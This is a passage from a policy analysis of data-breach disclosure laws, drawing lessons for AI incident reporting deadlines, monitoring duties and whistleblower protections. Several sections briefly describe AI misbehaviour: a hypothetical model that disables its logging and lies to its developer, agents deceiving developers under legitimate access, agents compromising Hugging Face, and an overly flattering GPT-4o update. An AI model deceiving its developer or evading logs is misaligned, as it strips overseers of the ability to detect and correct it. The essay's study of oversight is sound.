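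The published version of *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used victims' reports to the Federal Trade Commission to measure identity theft. States adopted breach laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in reported identity theft between states that had just adopted a law and states that had not. They had 800 observations, one for each state in each half-year from 2002 to 2009, and controlled for income, unemployment, population and other consumer fraud. On average, the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1%. The estimate in the working version was 5.7%, and a version presented at a workshop in 2008, with data only up to 2006, found no significant effect. The effect is evidently small enough that the estimate depends on the data and the model.

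The laws could have reduced identity theft because people who received notification letters froze their credit, or because firms improved their security. Neither effect requires firms to detect more breaches than before. If most firms had responded by looking less hard for breaches, fewer victims would have received letters, so the fall in identity theft is some evidence against this. The evidence is weak, because better security could have reduced identity theft even if many firms were looking less hard.

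Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, measured the age of firms' web server software, which firms themselves control. A web server usually identifies the software version it is running, and the Internet Archive has stored this information for years. Murciano-Goroff used it to work out how old the software was each month at 213,810 American companies. To test the effect of California's 2002 law, the study compared firms based in California with firms elsewhere, using businesses such as restaurants and nursing homes whose customers live nearby. A florist in Ohio, for example, is unlikely to hold Californians' data, so the law should not have affected it.

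Among users of Apache, the most popular server software, the law led Californian firms to run software about 0.33 months (roughly ten days) newer than they otherwise would have. This is a 1.7% difference, given an average software age of 19 months. The version number was hidden in about a tenth of the observations, and different assumptions about those raise the estimate to as much as 2.7%. Firms with more than 250 employees responded more, with software up to 7.9% newer. There was no significant effect for Microsoft's server software, but Microsoft's servers reveal only the major version, so small updates would not have shown up.

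Installing updates helps prevent breaches, but a firm could keep its servers fully up to date and never read its access logs. The result therefore supports the first incentive but is not evidence about the second. Murciano-Goroff also describes work by Miller and Tucker, who found that firms encrypted more of their data in states whose breach laws exempted encrypted data. Encryption protects people, so legislators had reason to reward it. But the finding also suggests that firms notice which actions free them from having to disclose, and one of those actions is not looking for breaches.

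Research on whether breach notification laws reduce breaches has produced conflicting results, and *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, a 2024 paper on these laws, calls the question of their effectiveness far from settled. Greenwood and Vaaler found no reduction in breaches after states passed the laws. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* reports a significant reduction, using the same staggered adoption of the laws. Known breaches would also fall if firms stopped looking for them, but the second study has evidence against that explanation. It found that firms under the laws were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls. Those changes could well improve detection, and they are the closest this research comes to direct evidence that disclosure laws make firms look harder.

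In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2024) examined which provisions of the laws affected identity theft rates. For each state that adopted a provision, Kesari built a "synthetic" state, a weighted average of states without the provision, chosen to match the real state's identity theft rates before adoption. The estimated effect is the difference between the two states' rates after adoption. The estimate is only as good as the earlier match, which Kesari summarises with an imbalance score, where zero is a perfect match.

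| Provision | Change in identity theft reports | Imbalance before adoption |
|---|---|---|
| First breach notification law | −5.55% | 0.113 |
| Notice to a state regulator | −9.58% | 0.073 |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.71% | 0.021 |
| Individuals' right to sue | −3.40% | 0.026 |
| Duty to report stolen encrypted data, typically when the key is stolen too | −11.46% | 0.030 |
| No exemption for breaches the firm judges low-risk | +4.91% | 0.011 |
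| Fixed time limit for notifying consumers | −9.32% | 0.459 |

The estimate for time limits, which appears to favour deadlines, is the least trustworthy because its imbalance score is four times the next largest. It also compares laws that set any time limit with laws that only prohibit unreasonable delay. Most of the limits were 45, 60 or 90 days and applied to letters to consumers, so a legislator can't use the estimate to judge whether 72 hours works better than 15 days for a report to a public office.

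The result for regulators is more useful. It may arise because an attorney general can ask why a breach went unnoticed for a year and penalise a bad answer, which raises s, the extra cost of exposure. But Kesari cautions that the method cannot separate this from other explanations, such as regulators helping consumers to protect themselves. National firms may also follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, which would make the comparison between states less clear. And because the study again measures identity theft reports, a provision could have reduced them without helping any organisation detect breaches sooner.

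### How lawyers limit the written record

An organisation can also look for the cause of an incident and avoid writing down what it finds. Between 2020 and 2022, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed 69 people who deal with cyberattacks, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators, for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found lawyers often run the response to an attack, largely because lawyers can keep it confidential. In American law, attorney-client privilege protects communications made to obtain legal advice, and work-product immunity protects documents that a party or its advisers prepare because they expect a lawsuit.

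The process typically goes like this:

1. The company calls a lawyer, often from a list its insurer has approved, and the lawyer takes charge of the response.
2. The lawyer, not the company, hires the forensic investigators, so that their work counts as support for legal advice. Some lawyers insist on investigators who have little familiarity with the company's network, because a court could treat the work of a regular supplier as ordinary business.
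3. The investigators report to the lawyer, who restricts their contact with the company's staff and decides who inside the company hears the conclusions.
4. The lawyer asks for the findings orally or in a few slides, and tells the investigators not to write a final report.
5. If the investigators do write one, the lawyer edits it. One lawyer asked for no adjectives or adverbs, and a former investigator recalled two or three days of argument over whether to call a server vulnerable. Several lawyers keep out recommendations, because a company that ignored one would look negligent after its next breach.
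6. The lawyer often refuses to give written material to insurers, regulators or the police, because sharing it could forfeit the protection.

None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged a written report, and about half routinely told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. The practice spread after rulings in lawsuits over breaches at the bank Capital One and the convenience store chain Rutter's made lawyers doubt that they could keep such reports out of court. One lawyer said that about three-quarters of their cases had produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that at least three-quarters now did not.

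Lawyers were also less likely to want a report when the company had very poor security or was likely to be sued. The incidents a regulator would most want to understand are therefore the least likely to have a written report.

Privilege protects communications, not the underlying facts, so the time allowed for reporting runs even if nobody has written the facts down. Proving when that time started is difficult. Suppose that investigators tell a lawyer by telephone on day 4 that an intruder copied customer records, and the company files on day 14 under a 72-hour rule. To show that the report was late, a regulator needs evidence of the call and of what the investigators said. Under a trigger such as "determining", the company can also choose when to record its conclusion.

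The Twitter case depended on such evidence. The Irish Commission knew about the lawyers' assessment of 3 January mostly because Twitter described it. A company that claimed privilege over its lawyers' work might have kept that date out of the record.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews can't show how common each practice is or prove what causes it. They selected many of the law firms through insurers' approved lists, and lawyers who depend on insurers for work were especially likely to oppose written reports. They also interviewed no in-house general counsel. The lawyers worried mainly about lawsuits by customers, and nobody described skipping an investigation to avoid starting a notification period. So although the study is strong evidence that legal risk leads companies to write less down, it doesn't provide evidence that reporting deadlines lead them to investigate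 less.

A duty to keep records seems to help somewhat. One lawyer said that the GDPR and HIPAA often require a company to document what it found, and that the firm writes a separate report for this. Others said they might ask for a full report when a client faces close regulatory scrutiny. The state AI laws don't expressly require a developer to record incidents it decides not to report, so a lawyer handling such an incident has less reason to write anything.

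### Who would know about a failure inside a lab

Companies often learn that they have been breached from someone else, such as a criminal demanding a ransom, customers who notice strange charges, or police who find the data for sale. These outsiders raise q, the chance of exposure, which makes it riskier for a company not to look for breaches. An AI developer, however, may hold the only logs of what its model did inside its own systems, so outsiders may be less likely to expose an incident there.

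The difference matters most for deception of the developer, the one category of critical safety incident that requires no harm. When OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face could notice the intrusion itself. If a model working on a lab's own code disables part of its logging and lies about it, nobody outside the lab sees anything. Developers could therefore most easily fail to discover the category of incident that could give a state early warning.

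The cost of reporting, k, is probably lower for AI developers, because a report under the state AI laws stays out of public view and requires no letters to victims. Breach laws can be costly enough to affect a company's finances. *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* found that American firms held more cash after their states passed disclosure laws, which suggests that the laws had increased the risk from breaches. If k in the earlier example were $1 million instead of $5 million, looking would pay even with a 10% chance of exposure. But a developer might fear that a report would leak, prompt an investigation or delay a release, and nobody has measured how much these fears matter. Confidentiality also weakens the incentive to prevent incidents, because a developer has less to lose from a report that the public never sees.

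Developers have good reasons to monitor their models, since a model that deceives its developer is a defective product. But in a late 2025 comparison of eight companies, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, found no published framework from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI for reporting serious incidents. For the three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, it pointed to national rules that require providers to report unlawful content but are not aimed at catastrophic risk.

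Most of what the American labs published was about misuse by outsiders. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI issued eight reports on influence campaigns, hackers and other abusers of its models, describing their methods and the accounts it had banned. Anthropic published two reports on misuse of its Claude models in 2025. These reports show that both companies monitor their customers and will describe what they find. They are weaker evidence that the companies would be as open about failures of the models themselves, because a company has more reason to publish a report on a foiled influence campaign, which makes it look vigilant, than a report that its own model deceived it.

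Companies said more when the institute asked them directly. OpenAI said it had formal incident response plans, including some specific to AI safety, with escalation thresholds and staff on call. It also said it had withdrawn a GPT-4o update worldwide after finding that it flattered users too much. Z.ai gave the most specific answers. It said it could restore an earlier model everywhere within 12 hours, had a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster, and had run at least one full emergency drill in the past year.

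These answers mainly concern what happens after someone raises an alarm. A 12-hour rollback is little help if nobody notices the problem for two months. None of the answers states how long problems take to detect, what share of internal agent activity anyone reviews, or how long a typical alert waits before a person reads it. An official would need such figures to judge whether a developer was really looking for problems.

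The European code of practice is meant to give companies more sources of information about incidents. According to the institute, companies that sign it must follow news reports, research papers and incident databases, and must give users and other outsiders a clear way to report serious incidents. They must also keep the related documents for at least five years and include a timeline and root cause analysis in their reports to the authorities. These rules would be hard to satisfy if a company's lawyer wanted nothing in writing. But outside sources can reveal only what happened outside the company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to share information with each other about threats and vulnerabilities, but one of them has to find a problem before it can share it.

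### What whistleblowers can add

An employee may know about a failure that managers have not heard of or would prefer to keep quiet. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, explains how far California protects such employees. Any employee may tell the authorities if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, including by failing to report a critical safety incident on time. Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents may also report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law.

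The first protection may not help an ordinary employee who goes to the state on day 5. The developer has 15 days to report, so the employee may have no violation to point to yet. The employee also may not know whether the company has filed. LawAI notes a useful side effect for the most urgent incidents: a company that has already reported has a reason to tell its staff, so that they don't also report the incident to the Attorney General.

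Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for the narrower group. The company has to update the person who raised the concern every month and its board every quarter. This channel could do more to support reporting deadlines than the external protection, because a message in it is dated evidence that the company received the information, and the board update makes it harder for the company to claim it didn't know. If the message contained the relevant facts, a New York official could argue that the reporting period began when it arrived.

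The protections have significant gaps. LawAI points out that they do not cover outside evaluators or contractors, even though labs often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. It is unclear which employees belong to the narrower group. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is small for a company with revenues above $500 million, though an employee who suffers retaliation can also sue for damages.

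A whistleblower can report only what someone has already seen. This helps when an engineer has found a problem and a manager does not act on it, which is a delay in A or C, the awareness and classification stages. It does not reduce the delay in D when the evidence is in logs that no one has opened.

### Whether a duty to look solves the problem

Lawmakers could respond by holding organisations responsible for what they should have known (constructive knowledge), as HIPAA does, or by requiring them to monitor their systems. These approaches change incentives differently, though both are often described as diligence.

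Constructive knowledge raises s by making it more costly for an organisation to be caught not having looked, but it doesn't make getting caught more likely. In the first example, with a 10% chance of exposure and a $5 million cost of reporting, s would have to exceed $25 million before it paid to look. The state AI laws cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million. The GDPR's maximum of 2% of turnover would exceed $25 million for any company with revenues above $1.25 billion, so a large enough penalty could work in principle. But the penalty would apply only if an outsider discovered an incident that only the developer's logs recorded.

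A monitoring requirement avoids that weakness because an inspector can check it when nothing has gone wrong. The inspector can ask which agents the developer monitors, look at a sample of alerts and see how long each one waited for review. A developer that isn't monitoring then risks a penalty whether or not an incident is discovered.

The state AI laws only partly oblige developers to look for incidents. California and New York hold large developers to their own published frameworks for handling incidents. According to LawAI, California law protects employees who report that their company is ignoring its framework. But developers decide how much monitoring to promise, because they write the frameworks and the law sets no minimum.

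A developer could still get around a firm minimum. It could set its alerts to go off only in extreme cases, delete logs after a few weeks, or collect alerts that no one has time to read. Missing logs kept Twitter from identifying everyone its bug affected. A useful requirement would have to cover whether the software is running, how long the developer keeps its logs, and how soon a person reviews an alert.

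Such a requirement would also produce evidence that lawyers can't easily keep confidential. Schwarcz and colleagues describe a case in which Premera Blue Cross, a health insurer, tried to withhold security audits from the two years before its 2015 breach. The court didn't allow this because the audits were a normal part of the business, even though lawyers had supervised them. Routine monitoring of AI agents would probably count as normal business too. A regulator could then see the original alert and its date, even if everything the company wrote after calling its lawyers stayed privileged.

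## How firms use the time they are given

The consequences that can discourage an organisation from looking for an incident remain once it has found one. It has to report, but it often has some choice about when. Between 2017 and 2021, listed American companies took an average of 58.5 days to disclose a breach after discovering it, according to *Trends in Cybersecurity Breach Disclosures* (2022), a review by the commercial data provider Audit Analytics. Much of that time may have gone on necessary work, but companies may also have waited for a better moment.

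### Three reasons for delay

A company that finds an intruder in its network may need weeks to work out what the intruder copied and whose data it was. Washington State's breach law, as published in Justia's *2023 Revised Code of Washington* (2023), requires a business to notify residents within 30 days of discovering a breach, but allows longer if the business needs the time to determine the breach's scope and restore its systems. If the breach affects more than 500 residents, the business must also notify the state attorney general within 30 days. If it doesn't yet know all the facts, it must update that notice later, according to the official text from the Washington State Legislature. A business that is still investigating can therefore have grounds to notify residents late, but it should still send the attorney general an incomplete report on time.

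The police may also ask a company to delay its notice, because a public notice could warn a suspect. Washington allows this delay too. The argument for such an exception is much weaker under the state AI laws, since a confidential report to a state office is unlikely to warn anyone.

Strategic delay means waiting because it benefits the organisation. A company might hold back bad news until its executives have sold shares, or stay silent hoping nobody finds out, as Uber and Yahoo did. Strategic delay is hard to separate from the other two kinds of delay. A police request to hold off notification may suit a company that wanted to wait anyway, and an investigation that needs ten days may take thirty because nobody is in a hurry to finish it.

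Several kinds of data would help to tell them apart:

- A dated log of the investigation. If a company learned the last fact in its report on day 6 and filed on day 28, the investigation explains at most six days of the delay.
- The police request, with the date it was made and the date it lapsed.
- A calendar of events that made waiting valuable, such as quarterly results or share sales. One coincidence proves little, so this works best across many companies.
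- Filing dates before and after a change in the deadline. If reports cluster just before day 45 under a 45-day limit, and just before day 30 once the limit is 30 days, companies probably did not need the extra 15 days to investigate.

However, a cluster of notifications just before a deadline would not prove that firms had a strategic motive for waiting. Lawyers handling several cases may finish each one when it falls due, or use the remaining days to check their facts.

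### Choosing a busy news day

Researchers rarely see investigation logs, so the main studies of strategic delay rely on public dates and share prices. *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions* (Foerderer and Schuetz, 2022) tests whether companies announce breaches when the press is busy with other news. Its sample covered over 8,000 data leaks at listed American companies between 2008 and 2018, according to *How Companies Time Data Leak Disclosures*, a summary on the cybersecurity research site SoS-VO. Foerderer and Schuetz compared the announcement dates with days when many companies presented quarterly results. They also used the *Wall Street Journal* to measure "news pressure", or how busy the business press was each day.

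Companies were significantly more likely to announce breaches on days when there was a lot of other news. The pattern was especially strong for severe breaches caused by the company's own negligence or errors, and for leaks of health or identity data. Companies had good reason to prefer such days. The median announcement reduced a company's market value by $347 million when news pressure (the amount of competing news) was average, but by $85 million when it was one standard deviation higher, as it is on roughly the busiest sixth of days.

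The main alternative explanation is the corporate calendar. Companies review their legal risks when they prepare quarterly results, so they may disclose breaches in the same weeks that other companies report earnings, even if they aren't trying to hide anything. This could also explain why severe breaches show the strongest pattern, because they are the most likely to matter to the accounts. The difference in share prices doesn't settle the question, because investors would probably pay less attention on a busy day even if companies chose their dates at random. The $262 million therefore measures the benefit of good timing, not how many companies time their disclosures deliberately.

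In a press release from Foerderer's university, TUM (2022), the researchers recommend giving companies as little leeway as possible, since a longer deadline gives them more room to plan. A simple calculation suggests that the deadline would have to be very short to remove the benefit of choosing a busy news day. If news pressure varies independently from day to day along a bell curve, and companies can predict it, the busiest of three days would average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the busiest of the about 11 working days in a 15-day period would average 1.6. By the study's estimates, a company could get most of the benefit within 72 hours.

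In reality, busy days come in runs, because results season lasts for weeks. If the clock starts in a quiet month, a 72-hour period may contain no busy days, while a 60-day period will usually reach the next results season. The researchers' recommendation is therefore sounder than the calculation implies, particularly for the long deadlines common in American breach laws.

Companies can also supply the competing news themselves. *Strategic News Bundling and Privacy Breach Disclosures*, a study of breaches from 2005 to 2014, found that share prices fell by an average of 0.27% after news of a breach. It also found that companies released more good news than usual on the same day, and that each extra positive report could raise returns by 0.47%. Here too the reporting calendar could explain the pattern, since a company that discloses a breach alongside its quarterly results will have other things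 to announce.

### Attacks that outsiders revealed

Some companies know about an attack but say nothing until someone else reveals it. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading in such cases. They had earlier compared these attacks with ones that companies disclosed, using 276 attacks on 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. They counted an attack as withheld if an outsider revealed it after the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it. In a further 86 cases, an outsider revealed the attack and the company said it was immaterial. The table leaves these out and compares withheld attacks with disclosed ones, with share price changes measured relative to the market.

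| | Disclosed by the company | Withheld, then revealed by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 143 | 47 |
| Share price change after three trading days | −0.33% | −1.47% |
| Share price change after 30 trading days | −0.72% | −3.56% |
| Severity index, from 0 to 10 | 4.32 | 4.92 |
| Company's own damage estimate, as a share of its market value | 0.62% (19 cases) | 1.81% (13 cases) |

The researchers concluded that companies disclose the milder attacks and withhold the worse ones. But investors may have been reacting to the concealment as well as to the attack, because a company that hid one problem may be hiding others. The severity index and the damage estimates don't depend on investors' reactions to the concealment. Withheld attacks were also worse on these two measures, but chance alone would produce differences this large about one time in ten. Outsiders are also more likely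 to notice a severe attack, so the withheld attacks that come to light may be worse than the ones that stay hidden, and neither measure corrects for this.

The researchers also estimated how strongly investors must suspect a hidden attack before a company will disclose one. In their model, a company that stays silent still loses some value because investors allow for the possibility that it is hiding an attack. If they assign this a probability p, the company loses p × 3.56%, where 3.56% is the average loss from a withheld attack. The researchers assumed that disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the largest loss a manager would disclose. The average disclosed loss is 0.72%, so the largest is twice that, 1.44%. A manager facing that loss is indifferent between disclosure and silence when p × 3.56% = 1.44%, or when p is about 40%.

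This figure is fragile because the average fall in share price after a disclosed attack is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and using the companies' damage estimates instead of share prices raises p to 69%. The more reliable lesson is that a company has less reason to disclose when investors suspect nothing.

The study's results on delay are more relevant to deadlines. When companies disclosed attacks themselves, waiting two weeks or more made no significant difference to the share price. When outsiders revealed the attack, companies that had known about it for over two weeks lost 4.83% over the following 30 trading days, compared with 1.30% for companies that had known for less time. There were only 30 companies in the first group and 17 in the second, so the figures are imprecise, but they suggest that investors penalize delay only when someone else reveals the attack. If so,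 investors' reactions give a company little reason to disclose quickly when it is confident that nobody else will find out.

Managers' own financial stakes may also affect whether companies disclose attacks. Companies whose top executives had above-median holdings of shares and options withheld 33% of attacks, compared with 23% at other companies. This is consistent with executives trying to protect the share price, although companies that pay their executives largely in shares probably differ in other ways too.

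A clear legal duty seems to make companies more likely to disclose attacks. Companies incorporated in states that require notice to the attorney general withheld 11.8% of attacks, while companies incorporated elsewhere withheld 19.0%. That comparison rests on only six withheld attacks in the stricter states, and place of incorporation is a poor guide to a company's duties because breach laws generally depend on where the affected people live.

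The insider trading study supports the same conclusion. Amir and colleagues found that managers were less likely to trade before disclosure when state law clearly required them to report an attack than when it left the decision to their judgment. The clear duty may have made managers more honest, or it may only have shortened the time between discovery and disclosure, leaving them fewer days in which to trade. Either explanation favours a clear duty with a short deadline. The state AI laws have the deadline, but their definition of a critical safety incident leaves much to the developer's judgment, which also lets the developer delay classifying an incident.

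### How much of the delay a deadline can affect

A deadline that starts at discovery can shorten only what comes after it. Audit Analytics measured both parts of the delay at listed companies:

| Breaches disclosed in | Start of breach to discovery | Discovery to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2021 | Mean 92.6 days, median 24 | Mean 58.5 days, median 35 |
| 2021 only | Mean 42.2 days, median 17 | Mean 79.4 days, median 56 |

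The first column is mostly detection lag (D), and the second is mostly classification and filing (C + R). Awareness (A) could fall in either, depending on what each company meant by "discovered". Over the five years, about 61% of the average delay came before discovery. Much of this came from a few breaches that went unnoticed for a very long time, including one for 1,625 days. The median time to discover a breach was shorter than the median time from discovery to disclosure.

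In 2021, only about 35% of the average delay came before discovery. Ransomware may be part of the reason, because attackers reveal the breach when they demand money. Ransomware attacks in the data rose from 8 in 2019 to 46 in 2021. A blog post about the *Washington State Attorney General's Office 2019 Data Breach Report* notes that organisations recognise ransomware quickly but may take longer to resolve it.

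The five-year averages give a rough estimate of how much a deadline could shorten the delay before disclosure. The average total delay was 151 days. If every company had disclosed exactly 15 days after discovery, which is California's limit, the average would have been 108 days. With New York's 72-hour limit, it would have been 96. The 15-day limit would therefore have saved 43 days, and the 72-hour limit only 12 more. Those 12 days would matter more for an incident that the company detected at once, because they would then make up most of the delay.

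These figures could understate or overstate how long companies take to report a breach. Since 2011, only 48% of the companies' disclosures have given the date of discovery. A company that waited a long time has reason to leave that date out, so the true average may be longer. But the figures count days until the first public disclosure, and some regulators may have received a report before then.

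In a larger study, *Timing and Scale of U.S. Data Breaches* (2026), Jia, Pan and Shan analysed 19,255 American breaches from 2005 to 2024 and found an average reporting delay of 59 days, with a median of 30. The average is close to Audit Analytics' 58.5 days, but this is probably a coincidence. The researchers measured the delay from either the date the breach occurred or the date the organisation discovered it, so some of their delays include the time it took to detect the breach.

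The same problem affects their most striking result, that breaches by insiders took about 79 days longer to report than other breaches. Organisations may have delayed strategically because they were reluctant to admit that their own employees stole data. But employees with legitimate access are also harder to catch, and the study cannot separate the two explanations. AI developers could have similar trouble with detection, because an agent that deceives its developer while doing authorised work also has legitimate access, and its behaviour may look normal for a long time.

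### Washington's cut from 45 to 30 days

On 1 March 2020, Washington State cut its deadline for notifying consumers and the attorney general from 45 days to 30. We would expect many companies to have struggled with the new limit if they had needed the extra time for unavoidable work, but to have reported sooner with little difficulty if they had been waiting only because the law allowed it.

The Washington State Attorney General's published figures are not enough to answer this question, because they concentrate on what the office calls the "life cycle" of a breach. This is the time from the start of the breach until the organisation has restored its systems, and it does not include the time taken to notify anyone. The average life cycle rose from 139 days in 2018 to 277 in 2019, largely because organisations took longer to discover breaches. That increase of 138 days came before the shorter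 deadline applied. Changes in detection time could therefore easily hide the effect of cutting 15 days from the deadline.

Comparing reports from before and after March 2020 would be difficult for other reasons too. The same legislation widened the definition of personal information, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office, so the later reports include kinds of breach that the earlier ones did not. The office also pointed out in 2021 that the pandemic had increased people's reliance on online services. It received a record 286 breach notices that year.

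The state has the data for a better test. Each notice to the attorney general must give the dates of the breach and its discovery, if known, and the office knows when the notice arrived. A researcher could take only breaches that the old definition also covered, count the days from discovery to notice, and see what happened to the reports that used to arrive between days 31 and 45. Many breaches affect people in several states, so the researcher could also check whether the same companies became faster in states that had not changed their deadlines. Another check would be whether companies began to give later discovery dates, since a company could appear to report faster by claiming that it had found the breach later.

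National figures don't show that companies generally disclosed breaches faster after Washington's change. The median time from discovery to disclosure at listed companies in 2021 was 56 days, the longest of the five years and almost double Washington's limit. This does not show that the Washington law failed, because many of those breaches may have affected few people in the state, and others may have qualified for its exceptions. Kesari's estimate for time limits is also too unreliable to show whether the law worked.

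The Washington State Attorney General's Office's *2024 Data Breach Report* (2024) later recommended reducing the deadline to three days, which would have been the shortest in the country. It argued mainly that late notice harms consumers, and it offered no evidence that the 2020 cut had made companies report sooner. It cited a 2006 survey in which 30% of identity theft victims who discovered the misuse after six months or more had to spend at least $1,000, compared with 10% of those who discovered it earlier. That is a reason to warn consumers quickly, but it is little help in judging how much a state office gains from hearing about an AI incident on day 3 rather than day 15.

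Vermont's breach law may have the closest equivalent to California's 15-day deadline. According to the Washington State Attorney General's Office, companies must notify Vermont's attorney general within 14 days. Data on how companies behave under that rule would be more relevant to AI developers than data on letters to consumers.

### When a lab might want to wait

No AI developer's filing times are public, so outsiders can only infer whether any developer delays reports strategically. At least three events could give a developer a reason to wait.

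If a developer discovers a critical safety incident on 1 June and plans to release a new model on 10 June, its report is due by 16 June under California's law, so it can launch first and report afterwards. With a 72-hour limit, it would have to report by 4 June. The report would not itself stop the launch, but an official could ask questions at an awkward time, and employees who knew about the report might argue for a postponement.

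A share offering creates a different problem, because a report filed before the sale is a dated record that the developer knew of a serious incident. Investors who later lost money could use that record against the developer. Employees and executives may also be selling their own shares. The finding that companies withheld more attacks when their executives held more equity is relevant here, although those companies were already publicly traded.

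Litigation gives a developer a similar reason for caution. The exemption from public records requests does not by itself stop the other side in a lawsuit from seeking an incident report. A developer negotiating a settlement over harm from its model might prefer to settle before it reports a related failure to the state.

Confidentiality weakens these motives, and it almost eliminates the motive to choose a busy news day. A public notice can move a company's share price immediately, so the company gains by publishing it when investors are distracted. Investors don't see a confidential report unless it leaks, and then the leaker chooses the date, so filing during results season doesn't protect the developer.

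A developer could still gain by delaying a report until after a particular event. The median loss in Foerderer and Schuetz's study was $347 million on a day with average news pressure. If news of an incident would cost a developer that much, and a confidential report had a 5% chance of leaking before a planned share sale, the expected cost of filing before the sale would be about $17 million. Filing after the sale would still carry the risk of a leak, but much of the loss would fall on the new shareholders. The maximum penalty for a first late report is $1 million, so even this much weaker incentive to delay could outweigh it. The calculation leaves out the damage from being caught, which could be considerable if an employee went to the authorities first.

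Confidentiality also makes it harder for outsiders to detect strategic delay. Foerderer and Schuetz could compare breach announcements with the news because both were public, but nobody outside the state offices will be able to compare AI incident reports with launches and share sales.

The state AI laws require a developer to report when an incident happened but not when the developer learned of it, whereas Washington's breach law requires both dates. Without the second date, an official cannot tell from the report whether the developer filed within 72 hours of learning of the incident or a month later. New York's Department of Financial Services could probably fix this by issuing a rule that adds three dates to the form: when the developer discovered the incident, when it received the first alert, and when it decided the incident was reportable.

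## Deciding what must be reported

A developer that has established what happened still has to decide whether the law requires a report. This is classification, or C in the breakdown of the time to report. An organisation can get it wrong by reporting an incident below the reporting threshold or by not reporting one above it. Breach law offers better evidence of the first mistake, because a failure to report usually leaves no record.

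### Weighing a report against silence

Suppose that a company decides purely on cost, and let:

- p be the chance that the incident is reportable;
- q be the chance that the authority finds out if the company stays silent;
- F be the penalty for not reporting;
- c be the cost of reporting.

A company that doesn't report an incident pays the penalty only if the incident was reportable and the authority finds out. Its expected penalty is p × q × F, where p is the probability that the incident was reportable, q is the probability that the authority finds out about a reportable incident, and F is the penalty. If reporting costs c, it is cheaper than staying silent when p × q × F > c.

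An incident might have a 30% chance of being reportable, a 10% chance of being discovered and a reporting cost of $50,000. If the penalty is $1 million, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.1 × $1 million = $30,000, which is less than the cost of reporting, so the company stays silent. If the penalty is $10 million, the expected penalty is $300,000, and the company reports. These figures are illustrative, and a real company could only guess at the two probabilities.

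Dividing the same condition by q × F gives p > c / (q × F), so a company reports only if it is more than 50% sure that an incident is reportable when the penalty is $1 million, or more than 5% sure when the penalty is $10 million. With the smaller penalty, it doesn't report an incident that is 45% likely to be reportable, while with the larger one it reports an incident that is only 6% likely to be, which is defensive over-reporting. A higher penalty therefore leads to fewer missed reports but more unnecessary ones. A clearer definition of a reportable incident can reduce both, because it moves p closer to 0 or 1.

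In *An Analysis of the Effectiveness of the EU Data Breach Notification Obligation*, Nieuwesteeg and Faure (2018) similarly multiply the size of a fine by the likelihood of detection and compare the result with what disclosure costs the company. They predicted that the GDPR's high fines and vague threshold could lead some companies to report trivial breaches "on the safe side", while the low chance of detection could lead others to report nothing. This prediction was theoretical, since they wrote before the GDPR applied, and they could not say which effect would be stronger.

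They also give a reason to doubt that companies follow the formula closely. People facing a loss tend to gamble. In the $10 million example, silence has a 97% chance of costing nothing, and a manager may prefer that to a certain loss of $50,000 even though silence costs six times as much on average.

Reporting also has drawbacks beyond the work of filling in a form, since a notification can draw attention to poor security. An authority can offset these drawbacks by giving useful help to companies that report. Nieuwesteeg and Faure call this help a "digital first aid kit" and think it would be most valuable to the companies with the worst breaches.

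### Calls to the British regulator in 2018

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection authority, saw considerable doubt about the reporting threshold in the GDPR's first months. In the speech *CBI Cyber Security*, ICO deputy commissioner Dipple-Johnstone (2018) said the breach line had received about 500 calls a week since 25 May. In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after talking to an officer that the breach did not meet the threshold.

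The callers in that third asked the ICO for advice and then changed their minds, so the figure measures how often organisations were unsure or mistaken before they called. It is not the share of reports that were unnecessary, although people sometimes treat it that way. It leaves out organisations that filed an unnecessary report anyway, and those that wrongly assumed they had nothing to report and never called.

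Dipple-Johnstone did say that some organisations were over-reporting, and gave three reasons. Some wanted to be transparent, some were managing what they saw as a risk to themselves, and some thought they had to report everything. Only the second group behaved as the formula predicts. A smaller penalty would not have changed the third group's behaviour, but clearer guidance might have. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, blamed a lack of detailed guidance as well as fear of fines, and pointed out that companies had to judge the risk very early, when they knew least.

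A telephone call can resolve that uncertainty at little cost. In the $10 million example, the company reports every incident at $50,000 each. If a free call told it which incidents were reportable, it would report only 30% of them and save an average of $35,000 per incident. The call would also help in the $1 million example, where the company would otherwise stay silent and expect to pay $30,000 per incident. With a definite answer, it would report 30% of incidents, at an average cost of $15,000 per incident. Good advice can therefore reduce reporting in some cases and increase it in others.

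The ICO expected over-reporting to fade as organisations learned the new rule. An AI developer may never get enough practice to learn such a rule, since it might face a serious incident only once every few years.

### What companies filed under Item 1.05

The best record of over-reporting comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates publicly traded American companies. These companies announce important events on Form 8-K. Since 18 December 2023, Item 1.05 of that form has required them to disclose any "material" cybersecurity incident, meaning one that matters to investors. They must disclose it within four business days of determining that it is material, and must make that determination without unreasonable delay.

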